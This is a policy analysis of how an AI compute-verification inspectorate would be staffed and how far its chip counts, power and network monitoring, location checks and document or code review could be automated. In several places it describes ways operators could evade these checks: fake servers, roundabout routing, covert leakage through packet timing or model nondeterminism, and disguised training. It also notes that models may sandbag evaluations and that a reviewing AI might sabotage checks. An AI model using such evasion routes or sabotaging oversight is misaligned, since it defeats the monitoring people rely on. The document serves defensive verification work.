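A chip and data-center specialist judges whether a building and its equipment are what the operator declared. The replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro smuggling case show why reading labels is not enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), the accused allegedly kept thousands of them, and camera images show workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to empty ones. Switching on each sampled server would expose an empty shell, but not a working server with older, slower chips. To detect that, the specialist has to know what the inside of the declared model looks like, how much power it draws under load and how fast it should run a standard test.

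Specialists would also do power accounting, Scher and Thiergart's term for comparing the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should need. Suppose an operator declares 50,000 chips of 1,000 watts each. At Epoch AI's ratio of 1.74 watts for each watt of chip power, the hardware should use 87 megawatts. If the meter shows 95 megawatts, the extra 8 could power about 4,600 undeclared chips, or the operator may have added storage servers. The specialist would trace the cables to find out which. If specialists could predict consumption only to within 5 percent, up to 2,500 undeclared chips could go unnoticed.

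Undeclared rooms are the hardest case. A site might have one declared hall that needs 100 megawatts and transformers that can supply 160. The operator may be planning an extension, or there may be a second hall behind a wall. An inspector who only checked serial numbers against a list would miss the second hall, because every listed chip would be in its place. A specialist would look for it by measuring the building against the architect's drawings, tracing the cooling pipes and counting the circuit breakers.

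### Cryptographers and security engineers

Cryptographers and security engineers judge whether the inspectorate can trust its own evidence, and whether collecting it reveals more than the operator agreed to share. Attestation, for example, depends on a secret key inside the chip. An operator who extracts the key from one chip can use it to sign statements for a chip that has already left the building. If an inspector reported such a theft, a security engineer would have to decide how many other chips are affected. It may be only one if every chip has its own key, but if all 50,000 chips at a site share a key, the inspectorate can no longer rely on any attestation from that site.

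Measuring equipment needs the same scrutiny. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that recording a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing, even if the chip has confidential-computing features to shield that data from outsiders. They see no comparable danger in aggregated readings. But more detailed readings are better for telling training from inference, so someone has to choose a recording interval that serves the inspectors without exposing the operator's data. Time stamps are also a risk. If several sensors record the same loud noise or electromagnetic pulse, an adversary could compare the arrival times and work out where a secret military data center is. A chip specialist who can interpret a power meter's readings probably would not know what a foreign intelligence service could extract from them.

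The design work also involves ordinary engineering choices. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop where participants discussed how to build prototype network taps. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, while FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, have better security properties.

The engineers' design choices affect other staff. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves a visible trace, as with the IAEA's seals. Engineers can probably meet that standard sooner, but it works only if someone visits the site to look for traces, so it could require more field staff.

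### Machine-learning engineers

A machine-learning engineer judges whether a computation is what the operator says it is. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100s for 30 days and reports that the run achieved 25 percent of the chips' peak speed. The run would then have used about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 at which the workload-checking agreement requires a declaration. At 40 percent of peak speed, the same chips would have performed 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have had to declare the run. Chip counts and power meters show that the chips were present and busy, but only someone who has trained large models can say whether such a program would really run so slowly. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to estimate the best achievable speed, and the power use that should go with it, for a given workload and cluster.

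Recomputation also needs such judgments. When a laboratory repeats a sample of a declared workload, the results may differ slightly from the original because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. A machine-learning engineer has to set a tolerance loose enough to avoid casting suspicion on honest developers but tight enough to expose cheating. Baker and colleagues also call for tests that would detect code and data written specifically to fool partial recomputation. Writing those tests takes about as much skill as cheating would, because the engineer has to think like a developer who wants to cheat.

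Engineers would also have to correct the errors of automatic tools. Ansari reports that programs trained to recognize AI training from data such as power use and network traffic were right 95 percent of the time. Those results come from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested the programs against operators who disguise their workloads. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a program that classified 10,000 workloads would get about 500 wrong. If each error took an engineer half a day to resolve, the total would be 250 working days, more than one person works in a year.

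AI chips also run workloads other than AI, and Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modeling or financial calculations. A machine-learning engineer can tell that a program does not look like training, but may not know whether it looks like a real climate model. So the inspectorate would need a few scientists from other fields on call.

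When the inspectorate tests a finished model, the engineer has to consider whether the model is performing worse than it can, a problem known as sandbagging that Harack and colleagues list among the open challenges of model evaluation. They also doubt that people can add much to what tools find in very large objects, such as training data sets or finished models, which range from gigabytes to petabytes. They expect people to be more useful with short documents, such as a developer's plan for using a model. This suggests engineers should spend their reading time on plans and code and look at data mainly when a tool reports something odd.

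Finally, machine-learning engineers would advise on the thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because training runs keep growing. Scher and colleagues argue that thresholds should fall as algorithms improve. Both positions can be reasonable, because the European rule is meant to single out the leading models, whereas a halt agreement is meant to keep any model from becoming too capable. Engineers can estimate how capable a model could be trained with a given amount of compute in a given year, but governments have to decide where to set the limit.

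### Arms-control analysts

Arms-control analysts plan inspections, combine the evidence about each state and draft the findings. They are the only staff who see all the evidence, so they can catch discrepancies that a chip specialist at one site would have no reason to notice. Suppose a state declares 40,000 chips, inspectors find every chip in their sample, and each field team reports that its site complied. But customs records suggest that 55,000 chips entered the country. The other 15,000 may be in warehouses awaiting installation, or they may have been sold abroad or hidden.

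According to Krawec, IAEA analysts compare a state's reports, the findings of the agency's own staff, open sources and information from other states, and they review each state roughly once a year. A failure in one source may show up as a contradiction with another.

A government may tell the inspectorate about a suspicious building but forbid it to repeat the tip, because doing so could reveal the government's source. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. The analyst then has to give the inspected state another acceptable reason for a visit, such as an unusual electricity bill or a random selection rule that includes the building.

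A refused inspection is also hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that a state's refusal to cooperate could count as a presumed violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. Yet Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services protected him. An analyst who knows the country can help judge whether a state is more likely to be hiding a violation or to have another reason for refusing. The wording of a finding matters too. "Inspectors found no missing chips" and "inspectors could not establish whether chips are missing" may describe the same visit, and a government could use either to justify leaving the agreement.

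### The staff behind the inspectors

Before a team can enter a data center, it needs lawyers to settle what the inspectors may open. If a cloud company rents a locked cage in a building owned by a firm from another country, for example, someone has to know whether the agreement covers the cage before the team arrives. The verification protocol of the 1991 START treaty ran to 500 pages, according to Harack and colleagues, and it dealt with objects that were much easier to recognize than a workload.

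Interpreters need technical knowledge because an operator's engineer might say that a rack is "offline", and the inspectors have to know whether that means switched off or removed. Logistics staff book travel, arrange visas and get the team's instruments through customs, where equipment with strong encryption may need its own export license. Equipment technicians install and repair cameras, seals and taps, and assess why they failed. If a camera stops for six hours, the technician's opinion on whether the power failed or someone cut the cable may decide whether a challenge inspection follows.

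The inspectorate also needs information-security staff to protect its records. Harack and colleagues warn that armed forces that see AI chips as crucial to their power will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. The inspectorate's database would contain much of this information. The security staff would have to decide who may see the full list, and whether an inspector in the field should carry records for more than one site.

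The IAEA's vacancies show that inspections require a lot of support and training work. The IAEA's *Safeguards Operations Associate (G6)* (2025) is a vacancy notice that could fill several support posts across its inspection divisions and its Iran office. Its *Safeguards Training Officer (P4)* is a notice for a dedicated training post. An AI inspectorate would need trainers even more, because few recruits would know both data centers and treaties. They would also have to retrain the whole field staff whenever the chips or the procedures changed.

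### What makes each role grow

The need for chip specialists should grow roughly with the number of sites, and the need for machine-learning engineers with the depth of workload checks. Cryptographers should form a design team of roughly fixed size. Each of these rules needs some correction. No one has measured these effects, so the entries in the table are judgments.

| Role | If the number of sites doubles | If the number of declared workloads doubles | If a new family of chips appears |
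|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and equipment technicians | Almost doubles | No change | New checklists and spare parts |
| Chip and data-center specialists | Large rise at first, smaller rise afterwards | No change | Retraining |
| Cryptographers and security engineers | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Another design to test |
| Machine-learning engineers | Hardly changes | Between no change and double | New tolerances for recomputation |
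| Arms-control analysts | Small rise | Small rise | Hardly changes |
| Lawyers and interpreters | Small rise | Hardly changes | No change |

The number of chip specialists needed depends mainly on how many sites are new or rebuilt. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at a data center when they first confirm its hardware, then return when the operator changes equipment, when the other side asks for a challenge inspection, or at random. If 200 sites each received four visits a year and a specialist joined one of the four, specialists would take part in 200 of the 800 visits and technicians would do the rest. The specialists' share would be higher during rapid construction, because every new hall needs a first inspection.

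A lower threshold would also add sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as the threshold falls, since more actors would be able to break the agreement. Most of the added sites would be small and simple, so technicians would probably take on more of the extra work than specialists.

The need for machine-learning engineers depends on what the parties want to know about each workload. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud providers can tell from data they already collect whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the customer uses. Confirming which model or data the customer used is largely impossible without seeing confidential code or data. If checking a provider's records took 15 minutes per workload, a sample of 299 would take about nine working days. If reviewing the code and repeating part of the run took two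 days per workload, the same sample would take 598 working days, or nearly a year's work for three people.

The number of workloads inspectors must check depends on whether they want to detect a fixed share of false declarations or a forbidden run of a given size. As with chips, if 1 percent of declarations are false, a random sample of 299 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, however many workloads there are. But a cheat would not necessarily falsify a fixed share. Harack and colleagues consider a developer who splits one forbidden run into a thousand small workloads, and they think random tests would be enough to catch it. Among 100,000 declared workloads, those pieces are 1 percent, and 299 checks are enough, provided that each check can recognize a piece. Among a million, they are 0.1 percent, and inspectors need 2,995 checks for the same confidence. Parties that want to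 catch a forbidden run of a given size would therefore need more engineers or better tools as ordinary use of AI grows.

The size of the cryptography team would depend less on the number of data centers than the size of any other team. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends developing an open-source design for a processor that would check what an AI chip does. Manufacturers could add it as a separate chip or build it into a larger one. If they all used the same design, the team would hardly need to be larger for 2,000 data centers than for 200. If Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei each insisted on their own, the inspectorate would have to test four designs.

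Political distrust could also enlarge the team. Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers from rival states develop and test the equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or that the parties publish the designs and pay outsiders who find flaws. Joint development needs competent people on both sides, so it could take about twice as many engineers as the design itself requires. The inspectorate might employ only some of them, but it would need enough expertise of its own to settle disagreements between the two teams.

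The team would still be needed after the first devices worked, because new attacks would keep appearing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also makes the international technical body responsible for leading research on better ways to monitor chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to put them into enough chips. An inspectorate would therefore need security engineers among its first hires, well before most of the devices they designed were in use.

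Analysts' work grows with the number of states and companies that have significant computing power. Ten more data centers in a country that already has 50 add rows to an existing file, while the first data center in a country requires a new file, a new legal agreement and perhaps a new language.

### Checking the roles against published skills

Cankaya's report on the Berkeley workshop contains the most direct list of the skills that the field wants. On the technical side it asks for:

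- engineers who work with FPGAs, data-center networks, analog circuits and optical chips
- cryptographers and researchers in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit does what its designers intended
- specialists in cybersecurity, hardware security and the hardware of high-frequency trading
- machine-learning systems engineers
- independent hackers who like to break things.

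On the policy side, it calls for technology-policy researchers, veterans of arms control, diplomats and people who know the Chinese AI industry. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on another meeting about verifying AI development, gives a similar picture. The talks covered confidential computing, recomputation, analog sensors, formal verification and zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

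Both support the case for a dedicated design team, but they suggest that "cryptographer" is too narrow a description of its members. Most of the people on Cankaya's list would build or attack hardware. Machine-learning engineers are one of about ten entries, a much smaller share than one would expect for an agreement that involves checking workloads. This is probably because the list covers the people needed to build the tools now, while most machine-learning work would begin once inspectors used them.

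Neither source mentions electrical or building engineers, although an inspectorate would need them to trace power lines and find undeclared rooms. The field as a whole may have overlooked them. Ansari complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists have written almost all the literature on governing AI through hardware, without examining the engineering in detail. The engineers who have since joined come mostly from computing and may not think to examine the building.

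Job notices from the IAEA are a better guide to the daily work of a running inspectorate. *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (IAEA, 2024) covers posts in all three inspection divisions and in the Iran office, so the agency apparently recruits its ordinary inspectors as generalists who can work in any of them. It has separate posts for specialists. In May 2026, Italy's Permanent Representation in Vienna listed openings in the safeguards department for an analyst of state declarations, a statistical data analyst, a software engineer, a radioanalyst and a specialist in mass spectrometry. An IAEA list (2025) also includes the leader of a statistics team, an officer for integrating safeguards systems and the leader of a customer-service team. These lists show only which posts were open, so they can't be used to work out what share of the staff each profession makes up.

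The notices include at least one profession that the AI proposals leave out, the statistician. A compute inspectorate would need a few statisticians, regardless of the number of sites, to calculate how many chips or workloads to check and to explain to governments what a clean result does and does not prove. The IAEA hires statisticians for similar work.

The IAEA's *Senior Safeguards Analyst (State Declarations) (P5)* role accepts degrees in physics, chemistry, nuclear engineering, accounting, information science, computer science or international relations. Accountants would suit an AI inspectorate well, because reconciling a cluster's declared chip-hours with its capacity is bookkeeping. They could do much of this work without knowing how a model learns, and pass on any discrepancies.

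Experience will be harder to find than degrees. A job notice for a safeguards analyst on Jobijoba requires at least five years in nuclear non-proliferation, safeguards or related research. An AI inspectorate could not set an equivalent requirement, because almost no one has spent five years verifying compute. About 40 people attended the Berkeley workshop, and Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. He adds that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI treaty verification, which would be a serious problem for an inspectorate that needed Chinese staff to be credible in Beijing.

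### Whether a trained technician can count chips

A trained technician could do most of a chip count, because a checklist can describe nearly every step. The work is also largely repetitive, and few experienced hardware engineers would take a job that consisted of it. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), court records describe an inspection involving 2,107 servers. At five minutes per server and seven hours a day on the floor, two people working together would need about 25 days to check them all.

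The argument against technicians is that a checklist covers only the tricks its writers have thought of. The Super Micro case does not settle this, because outsiders cannot tell whether better-trained inspectors would have noticed the dummies earlier. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* notes that the indictment mentions an audit in August 2025 but does not explain how the physical inspections worked. An instruction to switch on every sampled server would probably have been enough to expose the dummies. A more careful cheat could install working servers with slower chips, and a technician would then need a speed test and someone to interpret the result.

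A reasonable compromise is a team of four with one specialist, who walks through the building while the others check the sample. At sites where nothing has changed since the last visit, the team could be all technicians and call a specialist at headquarters if something looked wrong. This works only if the operator lets them send pictures from inside the data center. Many would refuse, and then the question would have to wait until a specialist could travel.

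Technicians would be enough for some tasks under a halt agreement, such as confirming that chips stay switched off, which depends on someone being on site. Scher and colleagues point to American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspection staff are present. Approving a training run, however, requires someone who understands it.

### Whether one person can cover two roles

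The IAEA routinely combines roles in one job. Its *Instrumentation Engineer (P3)* describes an engineer who looks for vulnerabilities in new equipment, supports inspections in the field and, if the Board of Governors approves, also serves as an inspector. *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst) (P3)* describes an inspector who spends the day measuring nuclear samples in a laboratory. *Senior Inspector (P5)* describes an inspector who keeps procedures up to date, gathers material for the agency's reports and may also act as a division's quality manager or radiation protection officer.

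An AI inspectorate could also send its security engineers on inspections. An engineer who spent 30 days a year on inspections would do half the field work of an inspector who travels for 60 days, and would see how operators treat seals and cameras in practice. But the person who designs a seal should not be the only one who tests it, since designers tend to overlook their own mistakes. Even a small inspectorate would therefore need at least two people with nearly identical skills.

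Machine-learning engineers are harder to share because they remember what they have seen. Harack and colleagues observe that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped after a confidential check. An engineer who had read one developer's training code could hardly then inspect its main competitor. If five developers each insisted on their own pair of assessors, the inspectorate would need ten engineers, even if there were only enough work for four. The number of engineers would then depend on the number of developers as well as on the depth of the checks.

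Harack and colleagues describe ways to limit what assessors can pass on. Assessors could work in a data center that both sides monitor and report only a yes or no to each question, perhaps by raising a flag that observers outside can see. After leaving, they might have to stay away from government work and the main AI companies for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations. Each rule would protect the developers' secrets but make the job less attractive to the people best able to do it.

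Analysts can both plan inspections and review evidence, and the IAEA's senior inspectors do some of both. Having one person serve as both analyst and machine-learning engineer would be riskier, because few people have both sets of skills and a finding is more convincing if its author did not also choose the technical test behind it.

### Pay as a limit on the mix

According to pay figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, a senior engineer at a frontier company earns at least $500,000 a year, almost as much as five IAEA or OPCW inspectors in the middle of their pay range. Salaries for a staff of 100 people at $105,000 each would total $10.5 million a year. If ten of them were engineers at $500,000, the total would be about $14.5 million, and with 20 it would be $18.4 million.

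Paying engineers industry salaries would also cause trouble inside the organization, because an experienced team leader would earn a quarter as much as a newly hired engineer. If the inspectorate instead paid engineers an inspector's top salary of $130,000, an engineer who could earn $500,000 in industry would give up about $1.5 million over four years, plus any income lost to a later ban on industry work.

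The pay gap is probably smaller for most of the engineers an inspectorate would need, because the Uppsala figures are for senior people who develop frontier models. Repeating a declared computation takes less experience than inventing a new one, so a capable software engineer with some training could run the recomputations and pass on only the mismatches. A few senior engineers would still have to judge the mismatches and write tests that a determined cheat could not fool. Chip specialists and security engineers could also get well-paid jobs in industry, though the published comparisons do not cover them.

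Pay limits how deeply an inspectorate can check workloads more than how many sites it can visit. If governments agreed to a thorough review of training code but paid the usual salaries of international organizations, they might fill every technician post and leave the few senior engineering posts empty.

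## Which work could be automated

Machines can collect evidence for an inspectorate, review it, and judge it. A camera collects evidence when it films a server hall overnight, and a program reviews the footage when it picks out the ten minutes in which someone opened a rack. Judging the evidence means deciding whether that person was repairing a server or stealing chips. Automating collection saves travel, and automating review saves desk time. Machines that judged evidence would take over work from senior engineers and analysts, who are the hardest staff to find. The IAEA collects much of its evidence by machine, has begun to automate some of the review, and leaves judgment to people.

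### What the IAEA has automated

At many nuclear sites, cameras, radiation sensors and electronic seals send their data to the IAEA's offices, so inspectors no longer have to travel to collect it. Staff also notice sooner when a device is failing, and they use the connection to check that the agency's equipment is still in place. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA approved routine remote transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates, and it also relies on remote transmission at a new store for spent fuel on the Chornobyl site.

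People still have to review the images. By mid-2025 the agency had authorized deep-learning software, which learns from examples to recognize relevant movements, at seven Canadian facilities and had validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports a "substantial reduction" in review time but gives no figure. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a similar tool for Euratom, which runs the European Union's own nuclear inspections. According to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events that inspectors examine closely from 700 in six months to 11, or by 98 percent. Assuming each event takes five minutes, the work falls from 58 hours to less than one, which saves about seven working days every half year.

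The 98 percent figure calls for some caution because the Centre is describing its own product, counts events rather than hours, and reports no error rate. The figure also leaves out the time inspectors spent training the software and putting it through a long validation.

Other IAEA tools shorten visits but do not replace them. Spent nuclear fuel glows faintly under water, and inspectors check the glow to confirm that the fuel is there. A partly autonomous robot can now do this in the storage pond, so inspectors spend less time beside it and receive less radiation. But they must still bring the robot to the site and put it in the water. A new type of seal lets inspectors check on the spot whether anyone has broken it, so they send fewer seals back to Vienna. The agency has also installed an offline chatbot on its own computers. It mainly helps with administration, and the agency has published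 no estimate of the hours it saves.

All this equipment needs upkeep. In June 2025 the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 items in its registry, at headquarters and in 59 states, or over 200 per inspector on the earlier estimate of 260 inspectors. The items had cost more than €259 million. If they last ten years on average, replacing them costs about €26 million a year, slightly more than the whole 2026 budget line for instruments, which also covers staff. The agency expects replacement costs to exceed its historical funding starting in the late 2020s. By its own count of failures per use, its field systems work more than 99.9 percent of the time. It attributes this to spare capacity and preventive maintenance, and the maintenance requires staff.

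The 100-megawatt data center in the earlier example has about 800 racks. An AI inspectorate that put a seal on every rack at 200 such sites would need 160,000 seals, almost three times as many items as the IAEA's registry contains. It could instead use the IAEA's laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a protected area, so inspectors don't have to seal each container inside. By the end of 2024 the agency had installed these curtains at five facilities in four states. But technicians walk through a data center every day, so the curtain would constantly raise alarms unless software checked them against camera images and repair logs.

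The IAEA's record suggests that automation does more to help an inspectorate take on new work than to reduce its staff. The number of field verifications has hardly changed since 2018, although the agency now covers more sites. Budget limits may partly explain the steady number, since the agency could not have paid for many more visits.

### Locating chips without a visit

Location checks based on signal delay could replace some chip counts. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip in four milliseconds must be within 400 kilometers of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because signals take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays.

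Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version of chip location verification already works on Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The yearly server cost would pay the salaries of 24 to 119 inspectors at $105,000, the middle of the IAEA and OPCW pay range. The checks would save little money at a few dozen sites, but the cost of the servers should rise much more slowly than the number of sites.

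An operator can evade the check by sending signals along a roundabout route, so that the delay no longer narrows down the location. A fast private line can make a chip seem closer than it is if the inspectorate assumes ordinary internet delays. An attacker could also take over a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing more landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site.

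The proposal is meant to enforce American export controls, which often requires knowing only that a chip has not gone to China. An inspectorate would have a harder task, because a government could move chips from a declared hall to a hidden one 20 kilometers away. The move would lengthen the signal's round trip by only about 0.2 milliseconds, and ordinary network traffic could hide the change. A landmark server inside each declared building would locate chips more precisely, but the inspectorate would have to protect the server at every site.

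Suppose location checks and seals let inspectors visit each of 200 sites twice a year instead of four times. At 16 inspector-days per visit, the inspectorate would save 6,400 inspector-days a year, the work of about 107 inspectors who each spend 60 days a year in the field. But it would have to hire technicians for the servers, security engineers to protect the keys, and analysts to investigate chips that stop responding. If 0.45 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips need replacing each year, about 250 stop responding every day because of ordinary faults. Software could match most of them with repair logs, and analysts would investigate the rest. Chips in transit or in warehouses cannot respond, so inspectors would still have to visit the companies that ship and store them.

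Avellar and Grunewald also propose random chip returns. The authority picks serial numbers, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office for inspection. They suggest using American embassies, which would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number.

The method takes little staff time if each sample is drawn from a whole country. Sampling 299 chips, the same number as in a site count, four times a year would bring in about 1,200 chips per country. At half an hour each, they would take a third of one person's working year. If the inspectorate instead sampled 299 chips from each of 200 sites every quarter, it would handle about 240,000 chips a year and need 70 people for the checks alone. A site with 57,000 chips would also have to pull out 2 percent of them a year, more than four times the number it would normally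 replace.

The short deadline creates a staffing problem. An inspectorate has no embassies, and if it stationed two trained people in each of 20 countries, those 40 staff would spend less than a fifth of their time on returned chips. Inspectors would also learn little from the checks about where in the country a chip had been. A government that kept chips in a secret data center could take out the requested ones and deliver them within two days. Random returns are therefore better suited to detecting smuggling across borders than chips a state hides at home, and they could not replace visits to declared sites.

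Live video is a third way to avoid travel. An employee of the operator carries a camera through the building while an inspector elsewhere says which racks to open. If the operator's staff handled the equipment, two inspectors could direct the smaller chip count from their desks in two days, which would take 4 inspector-days instead of 16. But people have reportedly deceived inspectors in person, and video gives them more ways to do it, including AI-generated images. Avellar and Grunewald recommend making unpredictable requests during the session, using signed video and placing any fixed cameras within view of one another. Even so, they rate video as less effective than a visit. It would suit a site that inspectors already know and that has changed little.

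### Monitoring what the chips do

Some tools for checking workloads monitor a data center's network connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device through which all traffic between a data center and the outside world would pass. For each batch of data, the device would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its content. The inspectorate would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

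Later the inspectorate picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce data that match them. Trusted computers then recompute the corresponding work. As with chip counts, the sample does not have to grow with traffic.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Simple optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's components send, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The device also overwrites unused fields in the data packets and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in the fields or the timing. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them.

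The hashes would spare inspectors some visits to collect logs, because the operator could not rewrite the record afterwards. But the design assumes that no other cable or transmitter connects the cluster to the outside world, so the chip and data-center specialists would have to search the building when the device was installed and again after every alteration. Field days might therefore increase at first. Laboratory staff would also have to run the checks. The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, but it would not prevent the computation itself.

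A large leak also remains, because AI models can give slightly different answers to the same question and an operator could encode a message in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They think more exact reruns could remove most of the leak. They have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

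Other tools monitor electricity. A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers users' questions, and a probe on the supply cable can record the pattern without access to the software. Since Ansari's review in April 2026, two groups have tested such methods against operators who disguise their work. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari's program reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip and that Gargiulo and Kulp's reached 97 percent on unfamiliar families of models. But against one disguise, a diluted form of light training, detection fell to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48 and 88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. An additional test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 percent.

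Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. His program learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. He collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200 chip. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he hid 188 bursts of training among permitted work, it detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

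The method moves much of the human work to the start. If an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the program can learn to accept training. When Kimpson added 18 intervals of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the program missed one kind of hidden run completely, and its normal behavior gave no sign of the failure. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings. They would also have to repeat them, because after a single day's recording the program flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. Later they would need to run some training themselves to test whether the alarm still worked.

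Suppose a site declares 20 kinds of work, and two inspectors record each one twice, on separate days, taking half a day each time. That makes 40 inspector-days, two and a half times what the smaller chip count needs. A new model or a software update could require new recordings. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, so nobody yet knows how the effort grows at a large data center.

False alarms would be the bigger burden. A site with 57,000 chips would produce about 155,000 a day if each chip had one every 8.8 hours. The table shows how many people the inspectorate would need there if each alarm took an assumed 15 minutes to resolve and one person worked 1,700 hours a year.

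| False alarms per chip | Alarms a day at the site | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| One every 8.8 hours | 155,000 | 8,300 |
| One a year | 156 | 8 |
| One every 100 years | 1.6 | 0.1 |

A single false alarm is weak evidence of the true rate, which could be many times lower or higher. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of chips at once. But an undeclared software update would do the same, because an alarm means only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare. Somebody would have to find out which had happened. In Kimpson's test, the program was in alarm almost all the time during ordinary scientific computing, which he had deliberately left out of the permitted work.

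Chips could also count their own operations, which would make some of this monitoring unnecessary. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because they are meant for debugging and operators can access them through the chip's built-in software. He thinks purpose-built counters still need research.

### Software that reads documents and code

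Document review is the easiest desk work to automate. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the work of checking licenses, invoices and shipping records. An inspectorate would use the models to compare declarations with sales and customs data. The IAEA already has software that helps staff enter paper declarations, and 127 states now use its online portal, which makes the information easier to analyze. Errors do limited harm because a person can check the original document.

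AI review of code would reduce the need for more expensive staff. Scher describes a system that screens the code, experiment logs and research documents of companies able to do forbidden research. It would report only what bears on compliance, for example that a program contains a new training method, without showing inspectors how the method works. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them.

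The same approach could detect people who use AI models for forbidden research by screening the questions they ask. AI companies already screen for other banned uses, so Scher expects little difficulty in adding one more. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Users might also disguise their requests, and a forbidden project could use chips that nobody monitors.

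Software might matter most under a halt agreement. The smallest clusters in the draft treaty could each need about 50 approvals of training runs a year. Assuming 10,000 such clusters and half an hour per approval, the inspectorate would need 147 people working only on approvals. If a program settled 95 percent of the cases, about seven would be enough. The inspectorate would also need engineers to test the program, update it when training methods changed, and confirm that the code it reviewed was the code the cluster actually ran. But a program that approves training runs would be making compliance decisions, even if people could reverse them.

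### Whether machines should judge

Confidentiality is a strong argument for machine judges. The inspectorate could run a program inside the developer's building, take out only a yes-or-no answer, and delete the rest, whereas an engineer would remember what they had seen. Developers would then have less reason to insist on their own assessors, and the inspectorate might not have to hire the six extra engineers in the earlier example. A program would also apply the same standard to every case, which tired reviewers may not.

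But a developer who knows that a program will read its code can write the code to mislead it. Scher lists three things the inspectorate would have to establish: that nobody can trick the reviewing AI into ignoring a violation, that the AI is not itself trying to sabotage the checks, and that it is good enough at the task. Inspectors would also have to know that every required review took place. The electricity tests show that trickery is a realistic worry, since programs that were right at least 97 percent of the time did much worse against a disguise they had not learned.

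Rival governments may also refuse to trust the same program. Most of the strongest AI models come from American and Chinese companies, some of which the inspectorate would inspect. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have much reason to accept a finding from the other country's model.

One answer is to build the model jointly, as Harack and colleagues suggest for measuring equipment. The IAEA and the European Commission jointly developed the software that inspectors use to review data from cameras and sensors, and the IAEA authorized it for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. But those two institutions are partners, whereas the American and Chinese engineers would each have to look for weaknesses planted by the other side. Hidden flaws are also harder to find in a trained model than in a camera, because nobody can read the model's billions of weights the way they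 would read a circuit diagram.

Publishing the reviewing program's code would let outsiders look for flaws, but it would also help developers cheat. A developer with a copy could keep rewriting its forbidden code until the program passed it. A seal can stay secure after its design becomes public because a forger still lacks the secret key inside it, but a reviewing program has no comparable key. The inspectorate could publish the method and the test results and keep the finished model secret, although governments would then have to accept part of the system on trust.

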